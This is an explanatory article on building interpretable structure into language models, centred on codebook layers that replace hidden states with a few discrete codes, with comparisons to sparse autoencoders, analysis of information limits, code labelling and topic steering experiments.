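# Discrete bottlenecks and decomposable representations built into language models

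## Hidden states, readability and what a built-in constraint changes

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, and usually nobody can tell by looking at the numbers what they stand for. Most research on this problem tries to interpret a finished model. A smaller line of work constrains the model during training so that part of its internal state must take a form people can inspect and edit, such as a handful of entries from a fixed list.

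### From tokens to logits

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix. The network combines that row with information about the token's position and passes the resulting vector through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. In the original transformer it had 512 entries.

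Each layer does two things to the state. The attention step compares the token with the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into non-negative weights that sum to one, and brings in a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens. No other step moves information from one token to another. The feed-forward step works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry (the classic choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries in the middle are the feed-forward neurons. Both steps add their results to the running vector and overwrite nothing, which is why researchers speak of a residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a whole layer into one line:

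$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

An example from Jurafsky and Martin illustrates what such a vector may contain. The text "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" can continue with "was too tired", where "it" is the chicken, or "was too wide", where "it" is the road. A model that processes text from left to right computes its state for "it" before reaching "tired" or "wide", so that state may need to include some information about both the chicken and the road.

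After the last layer, the model normalizes the state $h_L$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

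This last step is much easier to decompose than the rest of the network because multiplication by $W_U$ is linear. If the final state is a sum of two vectors $a$ and $b$, then $W_U(a+b) = W_U a + W_U b$, so we can calculate how much each vector contributes to a word's score. The normalization complicates this only slightly, because it subtracts the vector's mean, which is linear, and divides by its standard deviation, which for any given state is one number shared by all the parts. States in earlier layers can't be split this way because they still have to go through nonlinear steps in which the parts interact.

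### Loss and perplexity

The standard measure of a language model is its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the toy text above continues with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, and lower is better for both. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, in *Codebook Features* (2023), report a loss of 2.41 for an ordinary model with 410 million parameters after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity is $e^{2.41}$, or about 11.1, so on average its prediction is about as uncertain as an even choice among eleven tokens.

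Adding 0.1 nats to the loss raises perplexity by about 10.5 percent whatever the starting point, so small differences in loss are larger than they look. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparing two models' perplexities means little unless they share a tokenizer.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time, by noting what makes each neuron respond, mostly fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

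The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of hidden states, not as a single coordinate. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. They trained a model to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the model gave one dimension each to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the model stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

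Neighbouring corners of the pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one feature is fully on, a plain linear readout gives about 0.31 for each neighbour even though both are absent. For the two far corners it gives about −0.81, which a ReLU removes. Elhage and colleagues call these unwanted readings interference. A network can tolerate interference as long as features rarely occur together, and it is easier to limit in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalizes from toy models to real networks.

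The residual stream is also hard to read because nothing in the architecture singles out its coordinates. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model with entirely different numbers in every state. In practice some coordinates do stand out, though this doesn't make them readable. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports this effect and tentatively attributes it to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each dimension.

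### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, and few are active at a time, then it should be possible to find the directions. That is the job of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), used a simple version. It takes a state $x$, computes a longer list of feature activations $c$, and rebuilds the state from them:

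$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

Each row of $M$ is one feature direction. Training minimizes $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$, where the first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes total feature activation, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature by having a language model describe it from sample texts, then use the description to predict where else the feature would be active. Features from the SAE scored well above single coordinates and random directions in the early layers of a small model, but the advantage had almost gone by the last layer. Some were very specific, such as one that was active only on apostrophes. Removing it from the residual stream mainly lowered the logit of a following "s".

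However, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ never exactly matches $x$, and the difference can matter a good deal. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that replacing the real states inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same result looks less serious on another common measure, which compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by replacing the states with zeros. On that measure, the SAE scored 98.2 percent.

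Even with better reconstruction, it would be unclear why an SAE lacks a particular feature. Suppose a researcher looks for a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and does not find one. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues point out in *TopK Language Models* (2025) that the SAE may have failed to discover the feature, or the language model may never have represented the bridge as a distinct thing, and that a researcher cannot tell which from the SAE alone. SAEs trained on the same states from different random starting points also learn different features.

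Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), tested whether SAEs learn the right features. On synthetic data, where the true features were known, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of them while explaining around 71 percent of the variance. On real hidden states, they compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the trained ones. A good interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right features, though these results do not prove that SAE features are meaningless. The same caution applies to models with built-in structure when researchers grade them by the same kind of score.

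### Built-in structure

SAEs are post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training has finished. Probes, another popular post-hoc tool, are small classifiers trained to detect a concept in the hidden states. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can be perfectly accurate even when the model does not use the feature it detects. The alternative to post-hoc methods is to build interpretable structure into the model. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng et al., 2026) counts a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the critical path of computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output.

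Each half of the test is easy to pass without the other. An ordinary neuron lies on the path of computation, and changing it changes the output, but it is not readable. An SAE feature may be readable, and researchers can steer a model with it, as the apostrophe case shows, but they have to translate the edit back into the residual stream because the model runs without the SAE. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes SAE features as having no structural relationship to the prediction pathway. That is right about the architecture, but too strong if it is taken to mean that the features have no causal bearing on the output. Built-in structure requires the next layer to receive the readable representation itself, with no reconstruction error.

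A model can pass the test even if its readable part doesn't carry all the information it uses. Some designs let further information bypass that part through a side channel, because this improves the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues still classify these hybrids as intrinsic, and describe them as trading some structural fidelity for capability. This classification is generous, because a component can change the output when edited and still account for only a small share of what the model normally does.

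An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Suppose a classifier marks a film review as negative because of its length, but the explanation cites the word "dull". That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, while a faithful one that cited the length might strike most readers as absurd. A constraint on the path of computation guarantees part of faithfulness, because the rest of the network has to work with the listed components. It doesn't guarantee that the label a researcher gives a component is accurate. Gao and colleagues warn that sparse features may still mix several meanings, and that even intrinsic explanations can look plausible while misrepresenting the model's reasoning.

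### Training through a discrete choice

Many readable structures involve an all-or-nothing choice, such as which entry of a list to use or which words to keep, and these choices are hard to train with gradients. A gradient measures how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and training moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A tiny change in a weight almost never alters which option is chosen, so the gradient through the choice is zero almost everywhere. At the exact point where the choice flips, the output jumps and has no gradient.

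One workaround is the straight-through estimator. The network makes the hard choice when it computes its prediction, but the gradient calculation treats that step as smooth, usually as if it had copied its input. The resulting gradient is strictly speaking wrong, since it belongs to a different function from the one the network computed, but it often works. Tamkin and colleagues passed gradients only to the chosen entries, and trained networks 24 layers deep this way with a discrete choice in every layer.

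REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, makes the choice random instead. The network assigns a probability $p_\theta(z)$ to each possible choice $z$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights that govern the choosing, draws one, and observes the loss $L(z)$. The gradient of the expected loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[L(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

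which requires no derivative through the choice itself. In effect, training makes choices that led to low loss more probable. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. A network that decides for each of 200 words whether to keep it has $2^{200}$ possible selections, and each trial yields a single number with which to credit or blame all 200 decisions.

### Four kinds of constraint

The extent of this difficulty depends on what a design constrains. A codebook layer replaces its state with a few codes, which are learned vectors chosen from a fixed list, so the choice is fully discrete. In a second group of models, the prediction must be a weighted sum of fixed vectors, which belong to words in Backpack models and to named concepts in some others. The weights vary smoothly, so ordinary gradients are enough for training. TopK models keep only the $k$ largest activations in a layer and set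 the rest to zero, and gradients still flow through the activations that are kept.

Gao and colleagues sort intrinsic designs into five families, and these constraints fall into different ones. They place codebooks under concept alignment, with models that predict through human-defined concepts, and Backpacks under representational decomposability, which covers models that separate different factors of meaning within the hidden state. TopK models would fit best under latent sparsity induction, where training pushes an otherwise standard network to use few of its parts at once. The other two families are functional transparency, which covers networks assembled from simple readable functions, and explicit modularization, which covers networks divided into specialized modules. The fourth kind of constraint has no obvious place in this scheme because it restricts the input rather than the hidden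 states. A selector picks out some of the words in a text, and a second network, the predictor, classifies the text from those words only.

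## How a codebook layer replaces a hidden state with a few codes

The codebook layer is the strictest of the constraints on hidden states described above. Its output is an unweighted sum of $k$ codes. Tamkin and colleagues, who presented the design at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, usually gave each codebook 10,000 codes. In their language models, $k$ ranged from 1 to 100.

### Choosing and adding the codes

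Call the incoming vector the activation, $a$, and the codes $c_1, \dots, c_C$. The layer first computes the cosine similarity between the activation and every code:

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\|a\|\,\|c_i\|}$$

This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The layer then takes the set $S$ of the $k$ most similar codes and outputs their plain sum:

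$$\hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Suppose the activation is (3, 1), the codebook contains only (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and $k$ is 2. The cosine similarities are 0.95, 0.32 and −0.45, so the layer picks the first two codes and outputs (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1).

The output loses the activation's length, so (30, 10) would also have given (1, 1). It also loses the proportions, since the activation contained three times as much of the first code as of the second, and the output contains them equally. Adding the second code even makes the match worse here, because (1, 0) alone points 18 degrees away from the activation and the sum points 27 degrees away. The layer also has to pick two codes when none fits. Given (0, −1), it picks (1, 0) and (−1, 1) and outputs (0, 1), which points in the opposite direction. Such a bad fit is much less likely with 10,000 codes to choose from.

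The example leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the activation to a standard length before the comparison. Tamkin and colleagues apply it because they found that it improved accuracy and stability. This rescaling removes most of the information about the activation's original length. The output's length can still vary, but only because the codes have different lengths.

Tamkin and colleagues made each code either on or off, giving up information about strength, because graded activations can be ambiguous. If a feature in a sparse autoencoder has an activation of 0.52, it is unclear whether the property is weakly present in the text or the network is unsure that it is present. A network could also store several features along one direction by responding differently to low, medium and high values. They add that sparse autoencoders trained with a penalty on total activation don't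 force weak activations to be exactly zero, so information could travel through small values that researchers ignore. This is a little overstated, since the ReLU in a typical sparse autoencoder sets many activations to exactly zero, though small positive values can remain.

A code is either on or off, so it may be poorly suited to properties that come in degrees, such as how negative a review is. Tamkin and colleagues share this concern, and suggest that a network could use different codes for different degrees or switch on several codes at once. If it switches on several, someone who looks up the codes one at a time will miss part of the meaning.

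### Where the layers sit

Each transformer layer runs attention in several parallel units called heads, each with its own weights. The larger language model in *Codebook Features* has 410 million parameters, 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers, so each head produces 64 numbers per token. A matrix then projects the heads' outputs back into the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues put one codebook at each head, just before this projection. In other versions of the model, they put a single codebook after each feed-forward step, just before the step's output joins the residual stream.

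Both positions leave the residual stream itself unquantized. This helps training, because deep networks are hard to optimize without an uninterrupted path from the first layer to the last. A codebook on the stream would also have to compress everything from the earlier layers into $k$ codes, and do so again at every layer.

As a result, codebooks make the updates to the hidden state directly readable, but the state itself only indirectly readable. The projection after the heads is linear, so a code adds the same vector to the hidden state every time it is active. If every update came from a codebook, the final state would be the sum of these vectors and the token's embedding. But the 410-million-parameter versions had codebooks on either the attention heads or the feed-forward steps, so one of the two updates in every layer was still an ordinary continuous vector.

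The codebooks are also large. Each of the 16 heads in each of the 24 layers has its own codebook, which makes 384. Each codebook holds 10,000 codes of 64 numbers, so together they contain about 246 million numbers, 60 percent of the size of the original model. One codebook per feed-forward step, with 10,000 codes of 1,024 numbers, takes the same total space.

### From data compression to neural networks

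Tamkin and colleagues trace the method to an article on vector quantization that the engineer Robert Gray published in 1984. The method was originally meant to compress speech and images. The sender and receiver share a codebook, the sender transmits only the number of the entry closest to each vector, and the receiver looks the entry up. Gray's later survey, *Vector Quantization*, gives two conditions for a good codebook. Each vector must be assigned to its nearest entry, and each entry must be the centroid of the vectors assigned to it, which for squared error is their average. Alternating between reassigning the vectors and recomputing the centroids can never make the codebook worse. Statisticians call this procedure k-means clustering. In 1980, Linde, Buzo and Gray extended it to many ways of measuring error, and IEEE's *Vector quantization* describes their extension as the first practical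 way to design a codebook.

Some older compression schemes kept the information that a codebook layer discards. Gray describes schemes with one codebook for a vector's shape and another for its gain, which is roughly its size.

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, a neural network with a codebook inside it. An encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, the model replaces each vector with the nearest code in the codebook by Euclidean distance, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the codes. With 512 codes and a 32 by 32 grid, the codes took up about 43 times fewer bits than the original image, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier.

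The VQ-VAE is a network trained to reproduce its input, with a single bottleneck and one code per position. Tamkin and colleagues put bottlenecks throughout a network that predicts text, and add several codes together at each one. *Composite Quantization for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* described a similar sum in 2014, as part of a method for searching large databases. That method approximates a vector by adding entries from several dictionaries, whereas a codebook layer takes all $k$ codes from the same dictionary.

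### Training the codes and the network together

Tamkin and colleagues start from a pretrained model, because this is cheaper than training from scratch. They insert the codebooks and fine-tune the whole network on a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\text{MSE}\big(\hat{a},\, \text{sg}(a)\big)$$

The first term is the usual language-modelling loss. The second, the reconstruction loss, is the mean squared difference between the layer's output and its input, and $\lambda$ is 1. The stop-gradient symbol, sg, means that the gradient calculation treats $a$ as a constant. In the example above, the output (1, 1) differs from the activation (3, 1) by 2 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, so the reconstruction loss is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Reducing this loss lengthens the chosen codes along the first coordinate.

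The reconstruction loss is needed because cosine similarity ignores length. If a code grows to ten times its length, the layer will choose it just as often, but it will add ten times as much to the output. Tamkin and colleagues found that codes often did keep growing, which made training unstable. The reconstruction loss keeps codes close to the length of the activations they replace. The stop-gradient lets this loss move codes towards activations but not the reverse. They report that the network's capabilities suffered without the stop-gradient.

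Van den Oord and colleagues added a third term to the VQ-VAE's loss, the commitment loss, which pulls the encoder's output towards the chosen code. Without it, the encoder's outputs could keep growing faster than the codes adjust to match them.

Both designs use a straight-through estimator to get gradients past the choice of codes. In the VQ-VAE, the gradient at the decoder's input passes unchanged to the encoder's output. The codes receive no gradient from the decoder's error and learn only from the loss term that pulls them towards the encoder's outputs. In a codebook layer, the chosen codes do receive a gradient from the prediction error, and it is the same for each of them because the output is their unweighted sum. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would move by the same step, and (−1, 1) would not move.

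The error in a straight-through gradient depends on how far the codes are from the vectors they replace. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) presents the commitment loss as a way to limit this error by keeping the two close. The reconstruction loss in a codebook layer probably helps in the same way.

Tamkin and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the recipe in two models: the 410-million-parameter model, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, and a one-layer, 21-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The table gives the percentage of next tokens each version predicted correctly, with codebooks on the attention heads.

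| Training | Children's stories, 1 layer | Wikipedia, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 57.91 | 46.16 |
| Full recipe, but starting from random weights | 55.67 | 38.53 |
| Only the codes trained, on the language-modelling loss | 47.08 | 31.22 |
| Only the codes trained, on the reconstruction loss | 51.73 | 28.35 |

The last row is closest to what a sparse autoencoder does, since the model stays frozen and the codes are trained only to reproduce its activations. Accuracy fell by almost 18 percentage points in the 24-layer model, compared with about 6 in the one-layer model, probably because each codebook introduces an error, the next layer computes its activations from the faulty input, and a frozen network cannot learn to compensate. Training the codes on the language-modelling loss instead, with the rest of the network still frozen, did not solve the problem. It helped the larger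 model a little and hurt the smaller one, though this comparison is weak evidence because Tamkin and colleagues did not tune every variant thoroughly.

The second row is weaker evidence than it seems about building codebooks in from the start. The randomly initialized model apparently got only the fine-tuning, which was 20,000 steps for the Wikipedia model, while the model it was compared with had also been pretrained.

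Fine-tuning produces a new model because the whole network has to adapt, so what researchers learn from its codes may not hold for the original.

### How much information gets through

Since the output depends only on which codes the layer chose, we can put a limit on how much it can transmit. There are $\binom{C}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ codes from $C$, so the limit in bits is

$$\log_2 \binom{C}{k}$$

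One code chosen from 10,000 can carry at most 13.3 bits. Eight separate choices would give 106 bits, but the codes are summed, so their order does not matter. Eight codes can be arranged in 40,320 ways, which removes about 15 bits and leaves 91. For 100 codes, the limit is 804 bits.

A vector of 1,024 numbers takes up 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number. Rounding each number to one of 16 levels, known as 4-bit quantization, reduces this to 4,096 bits. Eight codes carry 45 times less information than the 4-bit version and 180 times less than the original. Tamkin and colleagues write that next-token accuracy usually falls by less than 5 percent even when the bottleneck shrinks the information in an activation more than a hundredfold.

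The reduction is elevenfold, not a hundredfold, in the most closely analyzed language model, which has 410 million parameters and uses eight codes per attention head. Each head produces only 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits, and the codes reduce this to 91 bits. Across the 16 heads of a layer, the codebooks can transmit 1,456 bits, about a third of what 4-bit quantization would allow. A version with 64 codes per head predicted text better but was no longer an especially tight bottleneck, because 64 codes out of 10,000 can carry about 554 bits, more than twice the 256 bits of a head quantized to 4 bits per number.

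These figures are upper limits, which a layer would reach only if it used every possible set of codes equally often. In practice, layers use codes very unevenly. In a version of the children's-story model with one code per codebook, a few codes were active extremely often and most hardly ever, much like word frequencies in a language.

### Grouped codebooks

A single codebook after the feed-forward step worked less well than codebooks on the attention heads, and raising $k$ brought diminishing returns. Tamkin and colleagues got better results by splitting the 1,024-number vector into 16 chunks of 64 and giving each chunk its own codebook. The layer chooses codes for each chunk separately and joins the results end to end.

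Product quantization splits a vector into parts and encodes each part with its own codebook. Jégou, Douze and Schmid (2011), in *Product quantization for nearest neighbor search*, used it to search billions of image descriptors. They wanted to represent a vector of 128 numbers with 64 bits. A single codebook would need $2^{64}$ entries, which is too many to store. Splitting the vector into eight parts, with 256 entries for each, gives the same number of combinations ($256^8 = 2^{64}$) but requires storing only 8 × 256 = 2,048 short vectors. For a fixed number of bits, however, they got smaller errors from a few large codebooks than from many small ones, so it is best not to split a vector into more parts than necessary.

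In the language model, grouping lowered the loss from 3.03 to 2.57, but the grouped version also used more active codes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping. The ungrouped version used 100 codes, while the grouped version used 64 in each chunk, or 1,024 in total, which is one for every number in the original vector. Tamkin and colleagues also had to raise the learning rate of the grouped codes tenfold, which added 4 to 5 percent to the accuracy and made training more stable.

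Grouping may also make the codes harder to interpret. The boundaries between chunks are arbitrary, and a feature spread over all 1,024 numbers will need codes from several chunks. The boundaries between attention heads were at least already used by the original model.

### Unused codes

Many codes never become active. Tamkin and colleagues counted the codes in use in a small four-layer model trained on strings of digits, with one active code per codebook. The first feed-forward layer used only 11 of its 10,000 codes, roughly one for each digit. No codebook in the model used more than 3,071. With 11 codes, a layer can transmit at most 3.5 bits, compared with 13.3 if it used all 10,000.

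Vector quantization researchers call this codebook collapse. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) notes that it can be particularly severe in large codebooks. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the network changing while most of the codes stay still. A training example updates its code and the network's weights. The new weights shift the activations of every other example, including some whose codes have not moved. If an activation shifts far enough, another code becomes its nearest match. The old code may never be chosen again, in which case it gets no more updates and cannot catch up.

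Lu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first also moves the codes that the layer did not choose towards the current activation, moving the nearest ones most. The second passes the entire codebook through a small trainable network, so that each update shifts every code. Both kept nearly all codes in use and improved reconstruction in a VQ-VAE trained on photographs of faces. It is unclear whether they would help a language model, particularly as Lu and colleagues observe that methods that use nearly the whole codebook still differ widely in performance.

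Unused codes may still be useful during training. Tamkin and colleagues got worse accuracy when they started with fewer codes than when they started with more than the model needed, even though many of the extra codes ended up unused. They suggest that these codes play some part in the optimization, but they did not find out what it is.

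## What the codes stand for, and steering by switching them on

To work out what a code stands for, Tamkin and colleagues looked up the texts on which it was active and guessed what those texts had in common. A code active near "candle", "matches" and "lighters", for instance, probably relates to fire. They then switched the code on and checked whether the output changed as they had predicted. Nobody has a complete list of the features a model needs for ordinary text, so the researchers began with an artificial language for which such a list exists.

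### A language with 100 states

The texts in this language were random walks through a finite state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the walk could move only to ten randomly chosen states, all equally likely. A walk through states 18, 00 and 39 became the string 180039, with one token per digit, so the model had to infer which digits belonged together.

Tamkin and colleagues trained small transformers on these strings. The models had four layers, four attention heads per layer and hidden states of 128 numbers. The next state is chosen at random from ten equally likely exits, so even a perfect model would have an average loss of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, per state. Each state is written as two digits, so the lowest possible loss is about 1.15 nats per digit. The last column of the table gives the percentage of moves in the model's own generated strings that followed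 a permitted exit. Picking states at random would score 10 percent.

| Codebooks on | Active codes per codebook | Loss | Next digit correct (%) | Valid moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.179 | 46.36 | 96.77 |
| Attention heads | 1 | 1.18 | 46.33 | 96.39 |
| Heads and feed-forward steps | 1 | 1.269 | 45.27 | 63.65 |
| Heads and feed-forward steps | 4 | 1.204 | 46.04 | 76.32 |
| Heads and feed-forward steps | 16 | 1.183 | 46.32 | 91.53 |
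| Heads and feed-forward steps | 128 | 1.178 | 46.38 | 95.82 |

Tamkin and colleagues chose to analyze the model in the third row. It is the easiest to read because it has only one active code in every codebook, but it is by far the worst at the task. More than a third of its moves were invalid, compared with about 3 percent for the ordinary model. The accuracy column doesn't show this, because a wrong prediction counts the same whether or not the predicted state was permitted.

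### Codes for states

In the last three feed-forward layers, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that were active on the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 of state 40. They call these state codes. Other codes were active on a particular digit when it followed a particular state. This machine has 686 such combinations rather than 1,000 because some of a state's ten exits begin with the same digit.

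They then treated each state code as a detector for its state. A detector's precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is the share of the state's occurrences that it detects. They compared each code with the neuron that had the highest precision at the same recall. The codes averaged 97.1 percent precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5 percent.

Tamkin and colleagues present this as progress on superposition and describe the machine as having far more hidden states than the network has neurons, which is true only if the 686 combinations count as states. The machine has 100 states, and each feed-forward layer outputs 128 numbers, which they count as its neurons, so each state could have had its own neuron. In practice the states did not each get their own neuron, and the codes are clearly easier to read than the neurons. But the precision figures come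 from the part of the task where superposition was not strictly necessary.

The combinations are the harder test. Tamkin and colleagues measured how many codes were pure, meaning active for only one state or one combination. Purity was very high early in the network and fell in later layers. The last feed-forward layer used only 247 codes, too few for each combination to have its own. States that shared a code tended to have similar probabilities for the next digit, and they suggest that the later layers are moving from identifying the current state to predicting what follows. If so, it is reasonable for states to share codes, but a label such as "state 40" would poorly describe what a late code does.

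Not every code had an obvious use. Some were active on all states beginning with the same digit, although these states have nothing in common in the machine, and others followed no pattern that Tamkin and colleagues could find. The same feed-forward layer could also hold different information at the first digit of a state than at the second.

### Swapping one state for another

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether the network uses the codes, because a code could reliably accompany a state without affecting the network's predictions. They replaced the active code with the code for a different state, ran the rest of the network, and compared its prediction with the prediction for the new state, averaging the difference over 500 random moves. Swapping the state codes in the feed-forward layers moved the prediction almost all the way to the one for the new state. Swapping the codes that represent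 combinations made the two predictions nearly identical.

Swapping codes in a single feed-forward layer, or in all the attention heads, had much less effect. Several feed-forward layers evidently hold the same information, so a researcher who changed only one might have wrongly concluded that its code hardly mattered.

These swaps are the best evidence that codes do what their labels suggest, but the test is less demanding than it sounds because only one code per codebook is active. That code is the feed-forward layer's entire contribution at that token, so swapping it replaces the layer's whole output. Researchers can also transplant whole outputs between two runs of an ordinary network. With a codebook, they can find the replacement by its label in a list, without running the network on a second text. The swaps all come from the one-code model. Testing whether a few swaps still work when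 16 or 128 codes are active at once, as in the models that are good at the task, would be more informative.

### Labelling codes in language models

Tamkin and colleagues analyzed two models of ordinary English, the one-layer model of children's stories (from the TinyStories dataset) and the 410-million-parameter model of Wikipedia articles (from WikiText-103). Both had eight active codes per attention head.

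Some codes in the larger model had narrow patterns. One was active on the names of months after a preposition, as in "in August", another on square units of area, and another on names beginning with B, including "Bahamas" and "Bockscar". The children's-story model had codes for fighting, negative emotions and fire. However, a code was not always active on the most relevant word. The code for fighting could be active on "the" but not on the adjacent "quarrel". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information on nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. This makes codes harder to label, because a reader has to consider the words around each activation as well as the word where it occurs.

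Most codes in the one-layer model had an understandable meaning. In a summary for the Stanford AI Lab, the three researchers write that many of the larger model's codes look uninterpretable at a glance, and they leave open whether more human effort or better training would help. They do not give a percentage for either model, so their examples show that understandable codes exist but give little indication of how common they are.

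They also compared codes with neurons in the larger model. They picked codes that seemed to have simple meanings and wrote a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, for each one. The pattern for years beginning with 2, for example, matched a 2 followed by three more digits. They repeated the precision test, counting the pattern's matches as the correct answers. The codes' average precision was more than 30 percent higher than that of the best neurons.

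Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the codes, because they chose codes that looked interpretable and then wrote the patterns to fit them. They argue that searching all 410 million neurons for the best match partly makes up for this, but 410 million is the number of parameters. A model of this size has roughly 100,000 feed-forward neurons, so the search had far fewer chances to find a match by luck. Single neurons are also a weak baseline, since Cunningham and colleagues had already found that sparse autoencoder features were easier to interpret than single coordinates in most layers.

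In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) later tested whether features are easier to interpret when they are strictly on or off. They trained relatives of sparse autoencoders on an already trained model with 135 million parameters, using graded feature strengths in one version and setting every active feature to exactly 1 in the other. The on-off features did better on average on an interpretability score similar to the one Cunningham and colleagues used. When the researchers weighted features by how often they were active, the graded ones did slightly better.

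The reason was a small group of on-off features that had no clear meaning and were active extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens. No graded feature in the same layer was active on more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suspect that when weak activations were forbidden, the information they had carried moved into these frequently active features. Their features were post-hoc, so the finding may not carry over to codebooks, but codebook models also have a few codes that are active far more often than the rest. If those codes are the ones that are hard to interpret, showing only clear but rare codes will make the model look more transparent than it is.

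### Steering the topic of a text

Tamkin and colleagues steered the language models with codes for whole topics, such as football or dragons. To find these codes, they listed every code active on more than half the tokens of some text, since a topic usually lasts longer than a word or phrase. They then read other texts on which these codes were active and kept the codes that repeatedly appeared with the same topic.

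To steer the model, they gave it a short prompt and switched on the chosen topic codes at every token of the prompt and every token it then generated. Each head already had eight active codes, so the topic codes had to replace some of them. In the milder version, a head's topic codes replaced an equal number of active codes, the ones least similar to the head's activation. In the stronger version, eight copies of a single topic code replaced all eight.

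The table gives the percentage of texts from the Wikipedia model that mentioned the topic.

| Topic | Topic codes used | Heads containing them | No steering | Milder version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 18 | 4 | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 18 | 8 | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 12 | 5 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 17 | 11 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

The milder version was enough for most topics in the children's-story model. Mentions of dragons rose from 2.5 to 65 percent, and mentions of fire from 2.5 to 100 percent.

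The steered texts are often grammatical and introduce the topic gradually. After the prompt "The war was fought", the unsteered Wikipedia model wrote about Austria-Hungary and Serbia in 1914. With the video-game codes switched on in just four of its 384 heads, it turned the war into a game that had won critical acclaim.

All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. With so few texts, a result of 47.5 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The rise from 7.5 to 95 percent for football is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences, such as 55 versus 75 percent for video games, are less certain.

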